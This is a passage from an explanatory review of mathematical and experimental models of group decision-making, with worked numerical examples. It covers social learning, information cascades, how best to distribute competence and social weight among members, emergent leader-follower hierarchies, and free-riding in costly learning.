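Up to the threshold, copying increases the better option's lead. Above it, support for the better option can settle at either a higher or a lower stable level, depending on whether it starts above or below the dividing line. A large group whose members all begin with their own judgement starts at 60 per cent and reaches the higher level. A small group that starts with a few mistaken members, or one that hears from a vocal minority first, may not. Above the threshold, a group can also keep an option after it has stopped being the better one, which is called lock-in.

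The threshold remains when Yang and colleagues give every member a mixture of individual and social learning, let members see only their neighbours on a grid, or add random noise. But limiting social learners can be a mistake if the people who favour the worse option are more stubborn. Suppose 60 per cent of individual learners would prefer the better option, X, on its merits, but those who hold X give it up more easily. The worse option can then win if everyone learns individually, and in simulations X has a chance of winning only when there are enough social learners. The biologist Iain Couzin and colleagues had found something similar in a model of animal groups, where uninformed members helped the majority prevail over a stubborn minority.

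### Answering one at a time or all at once

Yang and Grenier (2025), in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, use nearly the same equation to explain why experiments on yes-or-no questions disagree. Each member now has a social weight $s$ and chooses the right answer with probability $(1-s)I+s\,f(\tilde x)$, where $I$ is the chance of being right alone and $\tilde x$ is the share of right answers the member sees among the others. If members answer in turn, the first has a weight of 0 and later members have higher weights because they see more people. If they all answer at once and then revise together, everyone has the same weight. In both versions, strong social influence causes a bifurcation, a split from one outcome into two, so the group can end up either mostly right or mostly wrong.

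If social influence is strong enough and many groups answer the same question, their shares of correct members should form two clusters, whereas groups of people who answer alone should form one. Yang and Grenier checked this in four published experiments, using only questions that 40 to 60 per cent of people answered correctly alone. For each experiment, they fitted the share of correct members per group with one bell curve and with two, penalising the two-curve fit for its extra parameters.

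In the three experiments where people answered in turn, two by Frey and van de Rijt and one by Mori and colleagues, two clusters fitted the data better when people could see others' answers, and one fitted better when they couldn't. In the fourth experiment, by Becker and colleagues, people revised their answers simultaneously. One cluster fitted better in both conditions, though one of the two statistical criteria barely distinguished one cluster from two. Yang and Grenier attribute this to the experiment having only two rounds of revision, because their simulation of it also produces one cluster after two rounds but two after a hundred. Nobody ran the experiment for a hundred rounds, so their explanation is untested. The model's resemblance to the data is weaker evidence than the clusters themselves, because the simulations used a different strength of influence for the laboratory, online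 and simultaneous experiments.

Frey and van de Rijt found that seeing earlier answers made individuals more accurate and majorities less accurate. Yang and Grenier explain how, using an example of three groups of three people. When everyone answers alone, two of the three people in each group are right, so individual accuracy is 6 out of 9 and every majority is right. When they answer in turn, two groups become unanimously right. In the third, the mistaken member happens to speak first and wins over one of the others. The two unanimous groups each gain a correct answer, but their majorities were already right, so individual accuracy rises to 7 out of 9 while the number of correct majorities falls from three to two.

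The order of answering matters most when social influence is moderate. In simulations of groups of 21 on questions that most people get right alone, moderate influence made majorities more accurate if members revised simultaneously and less accurate if they answered in turn. Very strong influence reduced accuracy either way. The table above helps to explain the benefit of simultaneous revision. With $I=0.6$ and a social weight of 0.7, the dividing line is 42 per cent, so a group with only 9 of 21 first answers right (43 per cent) still tends to move towards the right answer. When members answer in turn, one early mistake can affect everyone who follows, before most members have contributed anything.

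All these effects reverse on questions that most people get wrong alone. When people answer in turn, copying then makes individuals less accurate but majorities more accurate, because early members who are right sometimes win over a group that would otherwise have been wrong. A group therefore can't know which procedure is better unless it knows whether most people would get the question wrong alone.

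### Imitation with a steady supply of evidence

Braha and de Aguiar (2024) reach a more favourable conclusion about copying. In *Emergence of Collective Accuracy in Socially Connected Networks*, they prove that the majority in a large connected group is more accurate than any single member, as long as private signals are better than chance.

In Braha and de Aguiar's model, some members never change their minds, $k_1$ of them right and $k_0$ wrong. The other members are free to change and can see everyone. At each step, a randomly chosen free member adopts the current answer of another member chosen at random. After a long time, the free members vote. Each is then right with probability $k_1/(k_1+k_0)$, which the researchers call the quality of a private signal. The free members have no evidence of their own, so all the information in the group comes from the members who never change.

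The fraction of free members who are right keeps fluctuating, even in a large group. As the number of free members grows, the long-run distribution of this fraction approaches the Beta distribution with parameters $k_1$ and $k_0$. The majority is right whenever the fraction exceeds one half. With two fixed members who are right and one who is wrong, a free member is right 67 per cent of the time and the majority is right 75 per cent of the time. With seven right and three wrong, the figures are 70 and 91 per cent.

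However, a free member who has been copying for a long time is a weak competitor. If the free members listened only to the fixed ones, each would still be right 70 per cent of the time in the seven-and-three case, but their errors would be independent, so the majority of a large group would almost certainly be right. When they also copy each other, the majority's accuracy stays at 91 per cent however many people vote, because all their views come from the same ten fixed members. With fourteen and six fixed members, it rises to 97 per cent.

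In a follow-up, *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2026) prove a result for any fully connected group with an odd number of free members, where copying is more common than its opposite and the fixed members favour the right answer. The majority in such a group is more accurate than one member, but less accurate than it would have been if the free members had never influenced each other.

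The favourable result also depends on perfect imitation. In the follow-up, members sometimes adopt the opposite of the answer they see. If they do so 1 per cent of the time, and seven fixed members are right and three are wrong, Braha and de Aguiar's formula gives a free member a 66 per cent chance of being right in a group with 101 free members, 57 per cent with 1,001 and 51 per cent with 10,001. The majority's accuracy also falls towards one half as the group grows. In a large group, free members mostly see other free members, so the reversals accumulate and outweigh the influence of the ten fixed members who hold the information. Without contact between free members, each would be right 69.6 per cent of the time whatever the size of the group.

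In Braha and de Aguiar's model, unlike in a cascade, the fixed members keep supplying slightly reliable information and nobody's choice is final. Members also copy one person at a time, with no extra pull towards the popular answer, which distinguishes the model from the S-shaped one of Yang and colleagues. Braha and de Aguiar's result is therefore compatible with both of those models.

### Members who choose when to decide

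In the queue models people answer in an assigned order, but in many real groups they answer when they are ready, and the timing reveals something about their evidence. *Asynchrony rescues statistically optimal group decisions from information cascades through emergent leaders* (2023) argues that others can infer confidence from the speed of a decision, so early decisions can start correct cascades. The same members treat all they hear as independent, and they often fall into wrong cascades if they all exchange opinions at once and add them up. Averaging the opinions instead solves the problem.

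Bate, Pilgrim and Mann (2026), in *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes*, model groups whose members also learn from those who haven't decided yet. Each member gathers noisy evidence continuously and commits to an option once their confidence reaches a threshold. A member deciding alone is right 73 per cent of the time. When the first member commits, the others add that decision to their own evidence. Anyone already leaning the same way passes the threshold and follows at once. Anyone leaning the other way holds back, which reveals their leaning to the rest. If many hold back, their hesitation can outweigh the first decision, and a second wave of members chooses the opposite option.

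Hesitation therefore reveals some of the information that a choice alone hides. In a very large group, everybody follows a correct first decision within two waves. If the first decision is wrong, almost half of the members follow it, while the others notice how many held back and choose correctly. Overall, members are right with probability 0.731 + 0.269 × 0.5 = 0.866. The cascade formula gives only 0.788 for members of the same competence who choose in a fixed queue.

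Members' accuracy peaks at a finite group size. In simulations, with 10,000 runs for most group sizes, accuracy was 80 per cent in groups of 15 and passed 86.6 per cent, the value for an infinite group, at around 200 members. It must eventually fall back towards that value as the group grows further, because somebody commits sooner in a larger group. The average decision takes 0.47 time units alone and about 0.07 in a group of 100, so when the first decision comes, the others have little evidence of their own. If that decision is wrong, a member of a larger group is more likely to be leaning the wrong way by chance and to follow it. When members are more competent, right 88 per cent of the time alone, their accuracy passes the infinite-group value for their level of competence at only about 20 members.

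The majority's accuracy, by contrast, keeps rising with group size. Even when the first decision is wrong, slightly fewer than half of the members of a large group follow it, so the majority is still right. Larger groups are therefore better for reaching a single collective answer, though an individual member is more likely to be right in a group of limited size.

Many members also remain undecided after the waves have passed. In groups of three, 22 per cent did, more often when the first decision was wrong. The undecided members go back to gathering evidence, but they are no longer a fair sample of opinion because they have all absorbed the same social information and their beliefs lie close together. The next to commit is usually the one whose belief was already nearest a threshold, and the accuracy of that decision falls from 73 to about 65 per cent as groups grow.

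Bate and colleagues' model assumes that everyone sees every decision instantly, knows how good everyone else's evidence is, and draws the right inference from others' silence. An experiment in which people decided whether to stay or escape is consistent with the model for small groups. Accuracy rose from 74 per cent alone to 79 per cent in groups of 3 to 17, and the model gives about 78 per cent for groups of 7 to 10.

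## Finding the best mix of competence and copying for a whole group

In the models so far, each member's competence was given, and the question was how much that member should copy. A group that is still recruiting or training people also has to decide how competent each of them needs to be. Competence takes time and money to acquire, so few groups can afford to make everyone an expert. In *Advantages of hierarchical organization*, Zafeiris and Vicsek treat competence as a limited supply and ask how to distribute it among members so that the group does as well as possible.

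### Sharing out a fixed amount of competence

Suppose five people will vote on a yes-or-no question, and the group can raise its mean competence to at most 0.7. If all five have a competence of 0.7 and vote independently, the majority is right with probability 0.837, as before. The group could instead train two members until they are always right and leave the other three to guess. The mean is still 0.7, because (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7. But the majority is now wrong only if all three guessers are wrong, which happens one time in eight, so its accuracy is 0.875.

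Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, bring together older theorems that make this general. If voters are independent and their mean competence is above one half, an unequal group is at least as accurate as a group of equals with the same mean. They warn against reading this as a benefit of diversity. An unequal group must contain some people who are better than the mean, and their votes help more than the weak members' votes hurt. For five voters with a mean of 0.7, the extreme case is three who are always right, one who guesses and one who is always wrong. The majority is then always right, but only because the three perfect voters outvote the rest. If nobody is worse than a guesser, the most accurate group of five with that mean has two perfect members and three guessers.

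Copying can increase the advantage, even if nobody knows who the experts are. Suppose each guesser adopts the first answer of one other member, picked at random. Two of the four people they might pick are experts, so each guesser is right 75 per cent of the time, and the majority is right 97 per cent of the time. If the two experts copied too, they would be right only 62.5 per cent of the time, and the average member would be back at 70 per cent. Random copying doesn't help a group of five equally competent members either. Each stays at 70 per cent, and their majority becomes less accurate than 83.7 per cent because some people's answers count several times and others' not at all.

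Arrhenius and Markström also consider a group with limited study time. In their simplest case, a voter starts as a guesser and gains accuracy in proportion to the time spent learning. With enough time for one person to reach 0.9, three people who split it reach only 0.633 each, and their majority is right 69.5 per cent of the time. When study time is short, three voters beat a single voter only if they learn more than twice as fast. To beat the single voter however much time there is, they must learn more than three times as fast. But if no amount of study can raise a voter's accuracy above 0.667, three voters with enough time reach 0.741 together. The group therefore does better to concentrate learning on a few people until they have little left to learn.

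### The model and its four tasks

Zafeiris and Vicsek ask the same question about groups of around 200 people who can see only some of the others. In every round, each member combines an attempt of their own with what their neighbours did in the round before:

$$x_i(t+1)=(1-s_i)\,f(\mathrm{Co}_i)\;\oplus\;s_i\,\langle x_j(t)\rangle$$

Here $x_i$ is member $i$'s answer, $s_i$ is the social weight and $\mathrm{Co}_i$ is competence on a scale from 0 to 1. The function $f$ turns competence into an attempt at the answer, and $\langle x_j(t)\rangle$ is the average behaviour of the neighbours. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for whatever way of combining suits the task, such as averaging numbers or counting votes. Competent members keep working on the problem, so new information enters the group in every round, whereas members in the DeGroot model only mix existing estimates.

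Members face one of four tasks:

- **Voting.** Each member guesses between two answers, with a chance of being right that is proportional to their competence. They then count their neighbours' guesses and vote. Performance is the share of members who vote correctly.
- **Number sequence.** The group estimates a list of ten numbers between 0 and 1, starting from random values. Competence sets how likely a member's own attempt is to improve their estimate in a given round. Performance is the share of the group's initial average error that it removes, so a group that goes from an error of 0.30 to 0.10 scores 0.67.
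- **Direction finding.** Members look for a fixed direction, turning by a small angle at each attempt. Performance is the fall in their average error divided by a half-turn. If the first directions point evenly all round the circle, the average error is a quarter-turn, so even a group that ends up perfectly aligned with the target scores only 0.5.
- **Flocking.** Members move across a plane towards a target and see only those within a certain distance, so their neighbours change as they move. Competence limits how far wrong a member's own estimate can be.

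Performance in the flocking task multiplies three fractions:

$$\mathrm{Pe}=\frac{D}{\langle n\rangle}\left(1-\Big\langle\frac{n^{\mathrm{alone}}}{n}\Big\rangle\right)\left(1-\frac{N_{\mathrm{lost}}}{N}\right)$$

$D$ is the distance to the target, $n$ is the number of steps a member takes to reach it, and $n^{\mathrm{alone}}$ is the number of those steps spent out of sight of all other members. The averages cover only the members who arrive, and $N_{\mathrm{lost}}$ of the $N$ members get lost. For example, a flock scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.68 if the target is 100 steps away, the members who arrive take 125 steps on average and spend a tenth of them alone, and one member in twenty gets lost.

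These scores mostly measure individual accuracy. A voting group in which 60 per cent of members are right scores 0.6, although a majority vote would give the right answer, and the score in the two estimation tasks is the members' average error. As the three-person example at the start showed, copying can greatly reduce members' errors without improving the group's combined answer. Choosing the best group by these scores therefore favours copying more than choosing it by the accuracy of its combined answer would.

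### What learning costs

To compare groups, Zafeiris and Vicsek subtract the learning cost from the performance:

$$F=\mathrm{Pe}-K\,\langle\mathrm{Co}\rangle$$

$F$ is the group's fitness, $\langle\mathrm{Co}\rangle$ is the mean competence of its members, and $K$ sets how much fitness the group loses per unit of mean competence. Most of the results use $K=2$, so an extra 0.01 of mean competence must raise performance by more than 0.02 to increase fitness. Since performance can't exceed 1, a group with a mean competence of 0.5 or more can't have a positive fitness. The five voters above have a mean competence of 0.7, so if they vote independently, 70 per cent of their votes are right on average and their fitness is 0.7 − 1.4 = −0.7. The choice of $K$ therefore guarantees that the best group has a fairly low mean competence, and the only open question is how that competence is distributed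 among its members.

In a voting group of 200, each correct vote adds 0.005 to performance. Taking one member from no competence to full competence raises mean competence by 0.005 and carries a penalty of 0.01, so it improves the net result only if it corrects more than two wrong votes. If everyone votes purely by their neighbours' guesses, the newly competent member's own vote doesn't change, so any gain must come from the people who can see them. If only two others see that member, the gain can at best offset the penalty.

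The cost depends only on mean competence, so it is the same for two members with competence 1 as for twenty with competence 0.1. In a real group, the last stage of expertise may be much harder to reach than the first, which would favour spreading competence more widely.

### Searching with a genetic algorithm

On the largest network, each group is a set of 408 numbers, a competence and a social weight for each of 204 members, so there are far too many possible groups to try them all. Zafeiris and Vicsek instead searched with a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. *Phenomenological theory of collective decision-making* (Zafeiris, Komán and colleagues, 2017) describes how one works in a later model of the same kind. The algorithm starts with a population of groups whose values are random. Every group attempts the task and receives a fitness. The algorithm then picks pairs of parent groups,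 choosing fitter groups more often, combines each pair's numbers into a new group, and makes small random changes called mutations. The new groups replace the old ones and the cycle repeats.

| Task | Generations | Groups per generation | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 7,000 | 600 | about 160 minutes |
| Number sequence | 3,000 | 700 | about 27 hours |
| Direction finding | 2,500 | 500 | about 50 days |
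| Flocking | 1,100 | 500 | about 45 days |

Breeding here is only a search method. It doesn't imply that real groups compete and evolve this way, and Zafeiris and Vicsek say explicitly that it has nothing to do with group selection in biology. The search may also miss the best possible group, because a population can settle on a good solution when a better but very different one exists. Zafeiris and Vicsek took the average distribution of competence and social weight across the 500 best groups as the optimum.

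In the flocking task the neighbours depend on who is nearby, but the other three tasks use fixed networks. Zafeiris and Vicsek used four kinds:

- a real friendship network of 204 American school students, with 1,012 links, in which a student may name a friend who doesn't name them back
- a hierarchical network of 200 members and 777 directed links, which starts as a tree and gains further links at random
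- a random network of 200 members and about 310 links, in which every pair has the same 1.5 per cent chance of a link, with any stray members then joined to the rest
- a small-world network of 200 members and 400 links, in which each member starts with four nearby neighbours and 15 per cent of the links then move to random places

### What the best groups look like

In every task and network Zafeiris and Vicsek used, the best groups had a few highly competent members and many weak ones. The number of members fell steeply as competence rose, but the distribution had a long tail of competent members and no sharp boundary between experts and the rest. Its shape was much the same when they halved the penalty on competence to $K=1$, and they saw no significant change for group sizes between 10 and 200.

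In the direction task on the friendship network, the algorithm adjusted competence and social weight independently. Most members ended with little competence and a high social weight. A smaller set had considerably more competence and mostly low social weights. The method did not require the algorithm to pair low competence with high social weight, so the pattern comes from the task. It agrees with the result of Tian and colleagues that the less accurate of two equally central members should have the higher social weight.

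The competent, independent-minded members also produce a hump in the tail of the competence distribution, where the number of members rises again before falling. *Why we live in hierarchies* (Zafeiris and Vicsek, 2017) adds that the hump appears in the direction and sequence tasks, but the tail is smooth in the voting task.

Zafeiris and Vicsek tested how much the shape of the competence distribution matters by comparing five groups with the same mean competence on the direction task and the friendship network. The first group had the optimised distribution. In the second, every member had a competence of either 0.1 or 0.9. The third had competences drawn from a uniform distribution, and the fourth from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) one. In the fifth, everyone had the same competence. In all five, each member's social weight was one minus their competence, plus or minus a random amount of up to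 0.1. After 20 rounds, the group with the optimised distribution had performed considerably better than the rest.

This comparison somewhat favours the optimised group, because the algorithm had 2,500 generations to tune that group's distribution, whereas the researchers chose the others by hand. The two-valued group used fixed levels of 0.1 and 0.9, and a search might have found better ones. So the experiment shows that the optimised group beats some common alternatives with the same amount of competence, but not by how much it would beat the best two-valued group.

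### Why two sharp classes do worse

Many earlier models of leadership in animal groups had only two classes, informed leaders and uninformed followers. Zafeiris and Vicsek think this arrangement does worse than a graded one because information spreads through it more slowly. Followers have high social weights, and in a large network many of them see mainly other followers. A group of such followers can agree on a wrong answer and keep it until a better one reaches them from outside.

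Information from an expert can spread slowly through a pocket of followers. Suppose ten followers all see one another, and one of them also sees an expert who knows the truth. All ten start with the same error, and in each round everybody adopts the average of the people they see. The expert gets a tenth of one member's attention, and the other nine followers learn from the expert only through that member. After 20 rounds the average error is still 82 per cent of what it was at the start. If each of the ten instead gives a weight of 0.1 to their own attempt, which can be very imprecise as long as it is right on average, the expected error after 20 rounds is only 10 per cent of the original, so a little competence inside the pocket helps far more than waiting for information from the expert.

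Zafeiris and Vicsek ran 100 trials of the sequence task on the friendship network with each type of group. With two classes, the spread of the members' errors shrank faster at first, but the decline slowed after a few rounds. With the continuous distribution, the spread kept falling steadily. In the flocking task, errors can have permanent consequences because subgroups that head off in different directions lose sight of each other and can no longer correct one another.

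The explanation assumes that followers cannot tell who is competent and that the group is too large for everyone to see everyone else. Two classes can be enough if either condition fails. In the five-person example, two experts and three guessers would always be right if the guessers knew whom to copy. The best mix also depends on whose interest it serves, since the same paper finds two more sharply separated classes when each member optimises for themselves.

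### How far the result reaches

All the evidence for the optimal mix comes from simulations, in which the researchers chose the size and form of the cost of competence and the rule for copying. Nobody has compared the performance of human groups assembled with different mixes of competence and social weight. The model is most useful for showing that a pattern can arise from a few assumptions, and the value of the result depends on how closely a real group meets them.

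The most restrictive assumption is that members can't recognise competence. Each member gives all their neighbours the same weight, although the best weight for an independent neighbour is proportional to that neighbour's precision. People in real groups usually have some idea who knows what, though they can be wrong. RSM Discovery, a magazine of the Rotterdam School of Management, describes a model in which a group with a powerful but less competent leader did worse than a group of equals, and the group that did best had its most competent member as a strong leader. If members can find the right person to follow, there is less need for intermediate levels of competence.

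The evidence that highly competent members should have low social weight comes mainly from the direction task, and the voting task supports it less strongly. In the voting result that Zafeiris and Vicsek present in most detail, everyone has a social weight of 1, so all members discard their own guesses and vote with their neighbours. Competent members help because others see their guesses, but they don't benefit from their own knowledge. This simulation can't show that experts should copy less, because it doesn't let anyone do so.

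The optimum had a similar shape on all four networks, but the groups may not have been equally accurate on all of them. Zafeiris and Vicsek give separate figures for each network only for the sequence task, where performance was between 0.65 and 0.69. The gap between networks shrank to about 0.01 once they had similar numbers of links.

### Groups that learn whom to follow

Members who get feedback can work out who is competent. *Hierarchical Self-Organization of Non-Cooperating Individuals* (Nepusz and Vicsek, 2013) simulates 256 members who repeatedly guess the state of an environment that changes from time to time. Each has a fixed ability, the probability of guessing right alone, and tries only to be right as often as possible. Members know only their own ability.

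Each round, members first ask for advice from those they believe to be the best, and weaker members ask more people. Each adviser can serve only a limited number of members and turns the rest away. The members an adviser accepts see that adviser's guess from the previous round, so the advice is out of date if the environment has just changed. Each member then takes a vote between their own guess and the advice, weighting each guess by how able they believe its source to be, and learns the true state at the end of the round.

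Perceived ability starts at the level of pure guessing and changes with experience. If there are five possible states, a member begins by assuming that everyone is right 20 per cent of the time. If eight of the first ten pieces of advice from one person are right, the estimate for that person rises to (8 + 1)/(10 + 5) = 60 per cent. The added 1 and 5 stop members from trusting or dismissing someone completely after one or two rounds.

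Groups organised themselves into hierarchies, with information flowing from the more able to the less able. How much they gained depended on how ability was distributed. Nepusz and Vicsek compared groups with the same mean ability, 0.25, and the same variance. When abilities followed a power law, with many weak members and a few very strong ones, the average member was in some cases right well over twice as often as they would have been alone. When abilities were uniformly distributed, the improvement was small. With a skewed distribution, most members ended up following a single leader, directly or through others, while uniform and normal distributions produced several competing leaders, each with their own followers.

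These results fit the skewed optimum of the earlier model, though Nepusz and Vicsek did not search for the best distribution of ability or penalise the group for its members' ability. The results also suggest that several levels of hierarchy form partly because advisers have limited time. Nepusz and Vicsek expect that if advisers could serve any number of people, a simple star would be possible, with a few very able members at the centre and everyone else copying them.

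The hierarchies were stable but not always the best available. When Nepusz and Vicsek added random errors to the members' judgement of one another for 3,000 rounds and then removed the errors, the group did better than before, because the errors had made members try advisers they would otherwise have ignored.

Tóth, Palla and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of leader-follower hierarchy among players in an on-line experiment*, turned this model into a game with human players. In each game, 30 to 50 players guessed the number of circles in images over about 40 rounds. They didn't know that the right answer changed every five rounds. Before answering, they could look at the previous guesses of up to ten others. Each adviser's tile grew darker as more of their advice turned out to be right. Two of the nine games were controls, in which clicking a player's tile secretly returned the previous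 answer of a randomly chosen player.

Advice networks grew more hierarchical over the seven normal games, while in the controls one measure of hierarchy stayed roughly level. Tóth and colleagues also measured each player's reach, the share of the group that could receive that player's information in at most two steps. Reach and score correlated at 0.518 in the normal games and 0.138 in the controls. People can therefore find better-informed advisers from a rough record of past success, without knowing anyone's overall score.

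The experiment doesn't test which mix is best, because it didn't vary how competence was distributed among the players or what it cost. The correlation also has more than one possible explanation. Good players may attract more requests for advice, but a player's score reflects the advice they took as well as their own skill at counting circles.

### Problems with several parts

One number is enough to describe competence at tasks such as finding a direction. But choosing where to build a factory involves tax law, transport, local education and more, and a person can be excellent in one of these fields and ignorant of another. Zafeiris and colleagues' 2017 study models a board of ten members who must solve 14 such sub-problems, and uses a genetic algorithm to find the best level of ability for each member in each field.

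Every member proposes a solution to every sub-problem, and the quality of a proposal equals that member's ability in the field. All members then score all the proposals. If a proposal has quality $Q$ and the person judging it has ability $A$ in that field, the score is

$$E=Q\,A+(1-A)\,R$$

where $R$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A perfect judge gives the true quality, and a judge who knows nothing gives a random score. A few members, usually those with high ability in the field, then speak, and each speech moves everyone else's scores a little towards the speaker's. The group adopts the proposal with the highest average score.

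The best board the algorithm found had one specialist per field, though one person could be the specialist in several fields, and some knowledge of other fields spread across the rest of the board. This wider knowledge helps because of the scoring rule. Suppose one member has an ability of 1 in a field, the other nine have 0, and everyone's scores count equally. Before any discussion, the specialist's proposal wins only about 39 per cent of the time, because nine of the ten scores are random. If the other nine have an ability of 0.2, it wins about 93 per cent of the time. Discussion reduces the difference, because the specialist does most of the talking. A single speech by the specialist raises the 39 per cent to about 79.

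This small amount of general knowledge adds very little to the total cost. Zafeiris and colleagues' typical cost for an ability of $A$ is $4A^4$, averaged over all members and fields, so it rises very steeply at high abilities. Nine members with an ability of 0.2 together cost 1.4 per cent as much as one complete specialist. If the group always adopts the specialist's proposal, the best balance between quality and cost is to train the specialist to an ability of about 0.85 rather than completely.

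When Zafeiris and colleagues allowed only abilities of 0 and 1, the best groups had lower fitness. They attribute this to the high cost of full expertise and the poor judgement of members who know nothing, as the calculations above suggest. The comparison therefore depends partly on the steep cost curve. With the linear cost of the 2013 model, nine members at 0.2 would cost nearly twice as much as one complete specialist, so general knowledge would no longer have a low cost.

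The evidence from real groups comes from scientific papers from 1997 to 1999. Each author's breadth was measured by how many subjects the references in that author's papers covered, and how evenly. Citations were counted nine to eleven years after publication. Papers by authors with greater average breadth tended to receive more citations. This is consistent with the idea that specialists should know something of their colleagues' fields, but it doesn't show that breadth caused the success. The measure also averages breadth across a paper's authors, so it doesn't show whether each team had a specialist for every part of its problem.

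In *Optimal collective decision making*, Berekméri and Zafeiris (2020) found that a hierarchy of this kind is worthwhile only under certain conditions. In their model, members try to learn the values of 20 facts about the outside world. They can observe a fact directly, which is accurate but takes ten times as much effort as talking, or hear about it from another member, who may be wrong. Each member can observe only a fraction of the facts. Berekméri and Zafeiris used a genetic algorithm to choose who talks to whom, how often members observe and talk, and how much weight they give to what they hear.

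When members could observe less than about half of the facts, the most accurate groups had no hierarchy and everyone talked to everyone. Above that level, a few members did most of the talking, and when everyone could observe everything, most of the others only listened. The talkers also tended to observe more and to give less weight to what they heard, which matches the combination of knowledge and low social weight in the 2013 study. When the aim was agreement, whether or not the answer was right, the best groups had equal members who all talked to one another, however much they could observe. Surprisingly, groups built for accuracy needed a higher average social weight than groups built for agreement, which did best when members gave roughly equal weight to their own view and the one they heard.

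## Who pays for competence

The genetic algorithm in the last section scored whole groups, so it could favour a group in which one member put a lot of effort into becoming competent, if the others gained enough from it. People who decide for themselves how much to learn weigh their own effort against their own gain. What they learn also helps everyone who copies them. If they ignore that benefit, the group learns too little, which is known as the free-rider problem.

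In the earlier example, two of the ten members learn, each with an error variance of 100, and all ten adopt the average of those two estimates. Suppose each member dislikes learning as much as 20 extra units of error variance. If a third member learned, everyone's error variance would fall from 50 to 33.3. That reduction of 16.7 is too small to make learning worthwhile for the third member, who therefore keeps copying, although the reductions across all ten members would total 167. Counting both error and the burden of learning, the group does best when seven members learn, but only two will.

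The members in Como and colleagues' game had no such conflict, because their competence was fixed and they only chose how much to listen.

### Voters who stay at home

In *Group Wisdom at a Price*, Michelini, Haret and Grossi (2022) study the problem for yes-or-no questions. Each member either makes an effort and votes, with a probability $p$ of being right, or abstains. The majority of the votes cast decides, and a coin toss settles ties. Each member gains 1 if the group decides correctly and loses $e$ if they voted.

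A vote changes the result only if it breaks a tie among the other voters, so every equilibrium with any voters has an odd number of them. The number is also limited, because each further voter adds less. If $p$ is 0.7, the first voter raises the group's accuracy by 0.2, the third by 0.084, the fifth by 0.053 and the seventh by 0.037. If voting takes an effort of 0.05, at most five people vote, however large the group is. The equilibria include five voters, who are right with probability 0.837, and a single voter, who is right with probability 0.7. A group of a hundred would do best with 37 voters, who would be right with probability 0.995.

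An agreement to vote doesn't solve the problem. If all hundred members promised to vote, each would end up with about 0.95 (near-certain accuracy minus the effort), better than the 0.837 that abstainers get when five people vote. But once everyone else is voting, any one member can stay at home, save the effort and leave the result almost unchanged.

When members differ in competence and voting takes little enough effort, there is an equilibrium in which only the most competent vote. Anyone else who voted would create ties and could only lower the group's accuracy.

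Members vote more when they know less about what others are doing. In one version of the model, each member sees only their neighbours and cares about the accuracy of the majority among them. In a ring of 99 people, either everyone votes or every third person does, and 33 votes give the right answer 99.2 per cent of the time. Voters believe their votes matter because they can't see the rest. But in a star, where everyone sees only the central member, that member's vote alone can be enough to stop everyone else from voting.

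### Choosing how precise to be

For numerical estimates, Kumar (2025), in *Endogenous Network Structures with Precision and Dimension Choices*, lets members buy precision before they average their estimates as in the DeGroot model. Kumar's measure of precision, $\tau$, is one over the standard deviation of a member's errors, so precision in the usual sense is $\tau^2$. With $\pi_i$ for member $i$'s influence on the consensus, each member minimises the variance of the consensus plus their own cost:

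$$\sum_k \frac{\pi_k^2}{\tau_k^2}+c_i(\tau_i)$$

Only one term of the sum depends on the member's own choice. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\tau_i^3=2\pi_i^2/c_i'(\tau_i)$. If each extra unit of $\tau$ costs the same amount $\kappa$, then

$$\tau_i=\left(\frac{2\pi_i^2}{\kappa}\right)^{1/3}$$

A planner who cared about all $n$ members would count the variance $n$ times, because everyone ends up with the same consensus. This changes the 2 in the formula to $2n$ and raises each member's best $\tau$ by a factor of $n^{1/3}$. In a group of four with equal influence and a cost of 4 per unit of $\tau$, members choose 0.315, while the planner would choose 0.5. The variance of the consensus is then 2.52 instead of 1, and each member's error and cost add up to 3.78 instead of 3. In a group of a hundred, members choose a $\tau$ that is too low by a factor of 4.6, which makes the variance about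 22 times too high.

Kumar presents the factor $n^{1/3}$ as a general result, but it is exact only for a constant unit cost. If the cost rises with the square of $\tau$, the factor is $n^{1/4}$, or 3.2 for a hundred members. The shortfall doesn't depend on the network in either case.

The network does affect who learns most. With a constant unit cost, a member with twice the influence chooses a $\tau$ only 1.59 times as high, but their precision in the usual sense (inverse variance) is 2.52 times as high. Because precision rises by a larger factor than influence, these choices satisfy Tian and colleagues' condition for unequal influence to be sure to help. Members with the same unit cost therefore divide the learning sensibly, but all of them learn too little.

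### Buying evidence in a queue

In the cascade model, members choose one after another, and each receives a free private signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their survey what happens when signals cost money. The first member buys a signal if it is worth the price, and follows it. The second can copy the first and be right 70 per cent of the time. Buying another signal of the same quality would not improve on this, because a signal that agreed with the first member's choice would change nothing, and one that disagreed would leave the evidence balanced. The second member therefore copies at any price above zero, and so does everyone after them. The group's accuracy stays at 70 per cent, compared with 75.3 per cent when signals are free.

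A queue can even be less accurate than people who never see one another. Suppose each member sees only the choice of the person before them, misreads it one time in twenty, and can buy a signal for 0.05. The first member buys one and is right 70 per cent of the time. The second and third copy, and are right 68 and 66.2 per cent of the time. The fourth would be right only 64.6 per cent of the time by copying, so they buy a signal and the cycle starts again. On average members are right 68 per cent of the time, whereas isolated members would all buy a signal and be right 70 per cent of the time. If a signal costs 0.1, the queue's average falls to 65 per cent. Nobody is worse off after counting the cost of signals, since anyone could have bought one, but the answers are less accurate.

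Numerical estimates reveal more than choices do, but they don't remove the problem. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Burguet and Vives in which members estimate a quantity in turn and each estimate reveals everything that member knows. Later members still stop buying evidence once the earlier estimates are good enough, unless the first small amount of evidence costs almost nothing.

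If it is expensive to find out what earlier members chose, the first few members rely on their own signals, so later members have more independent evidence.

### Rogers' paradox

The anthropologist Alan Rogers asked in 1988 whether being able to copy benefits a population at all. *The evolution of social learning*, a tutorial chapter also labelled *Model 18*, rebuilds his model with specific numbers. In each generation, members either learn for themselves (a social weight of 0) or copy a random member of the previous generation (a social weight of 1). Everybody starts with a payoff of 1 and gains another 1 for being right. Learners find the right behaviour with probability $p=0.5$, and learning lowers their payoff by $c=0.2$, while copying has no such penalty. With probability $v=0.9$ the world stays the same from one generation to the next, and otherwise all the old behaviour becomes wrong.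 Members with higher payoffs have more offspring, who inherit their way of learning.

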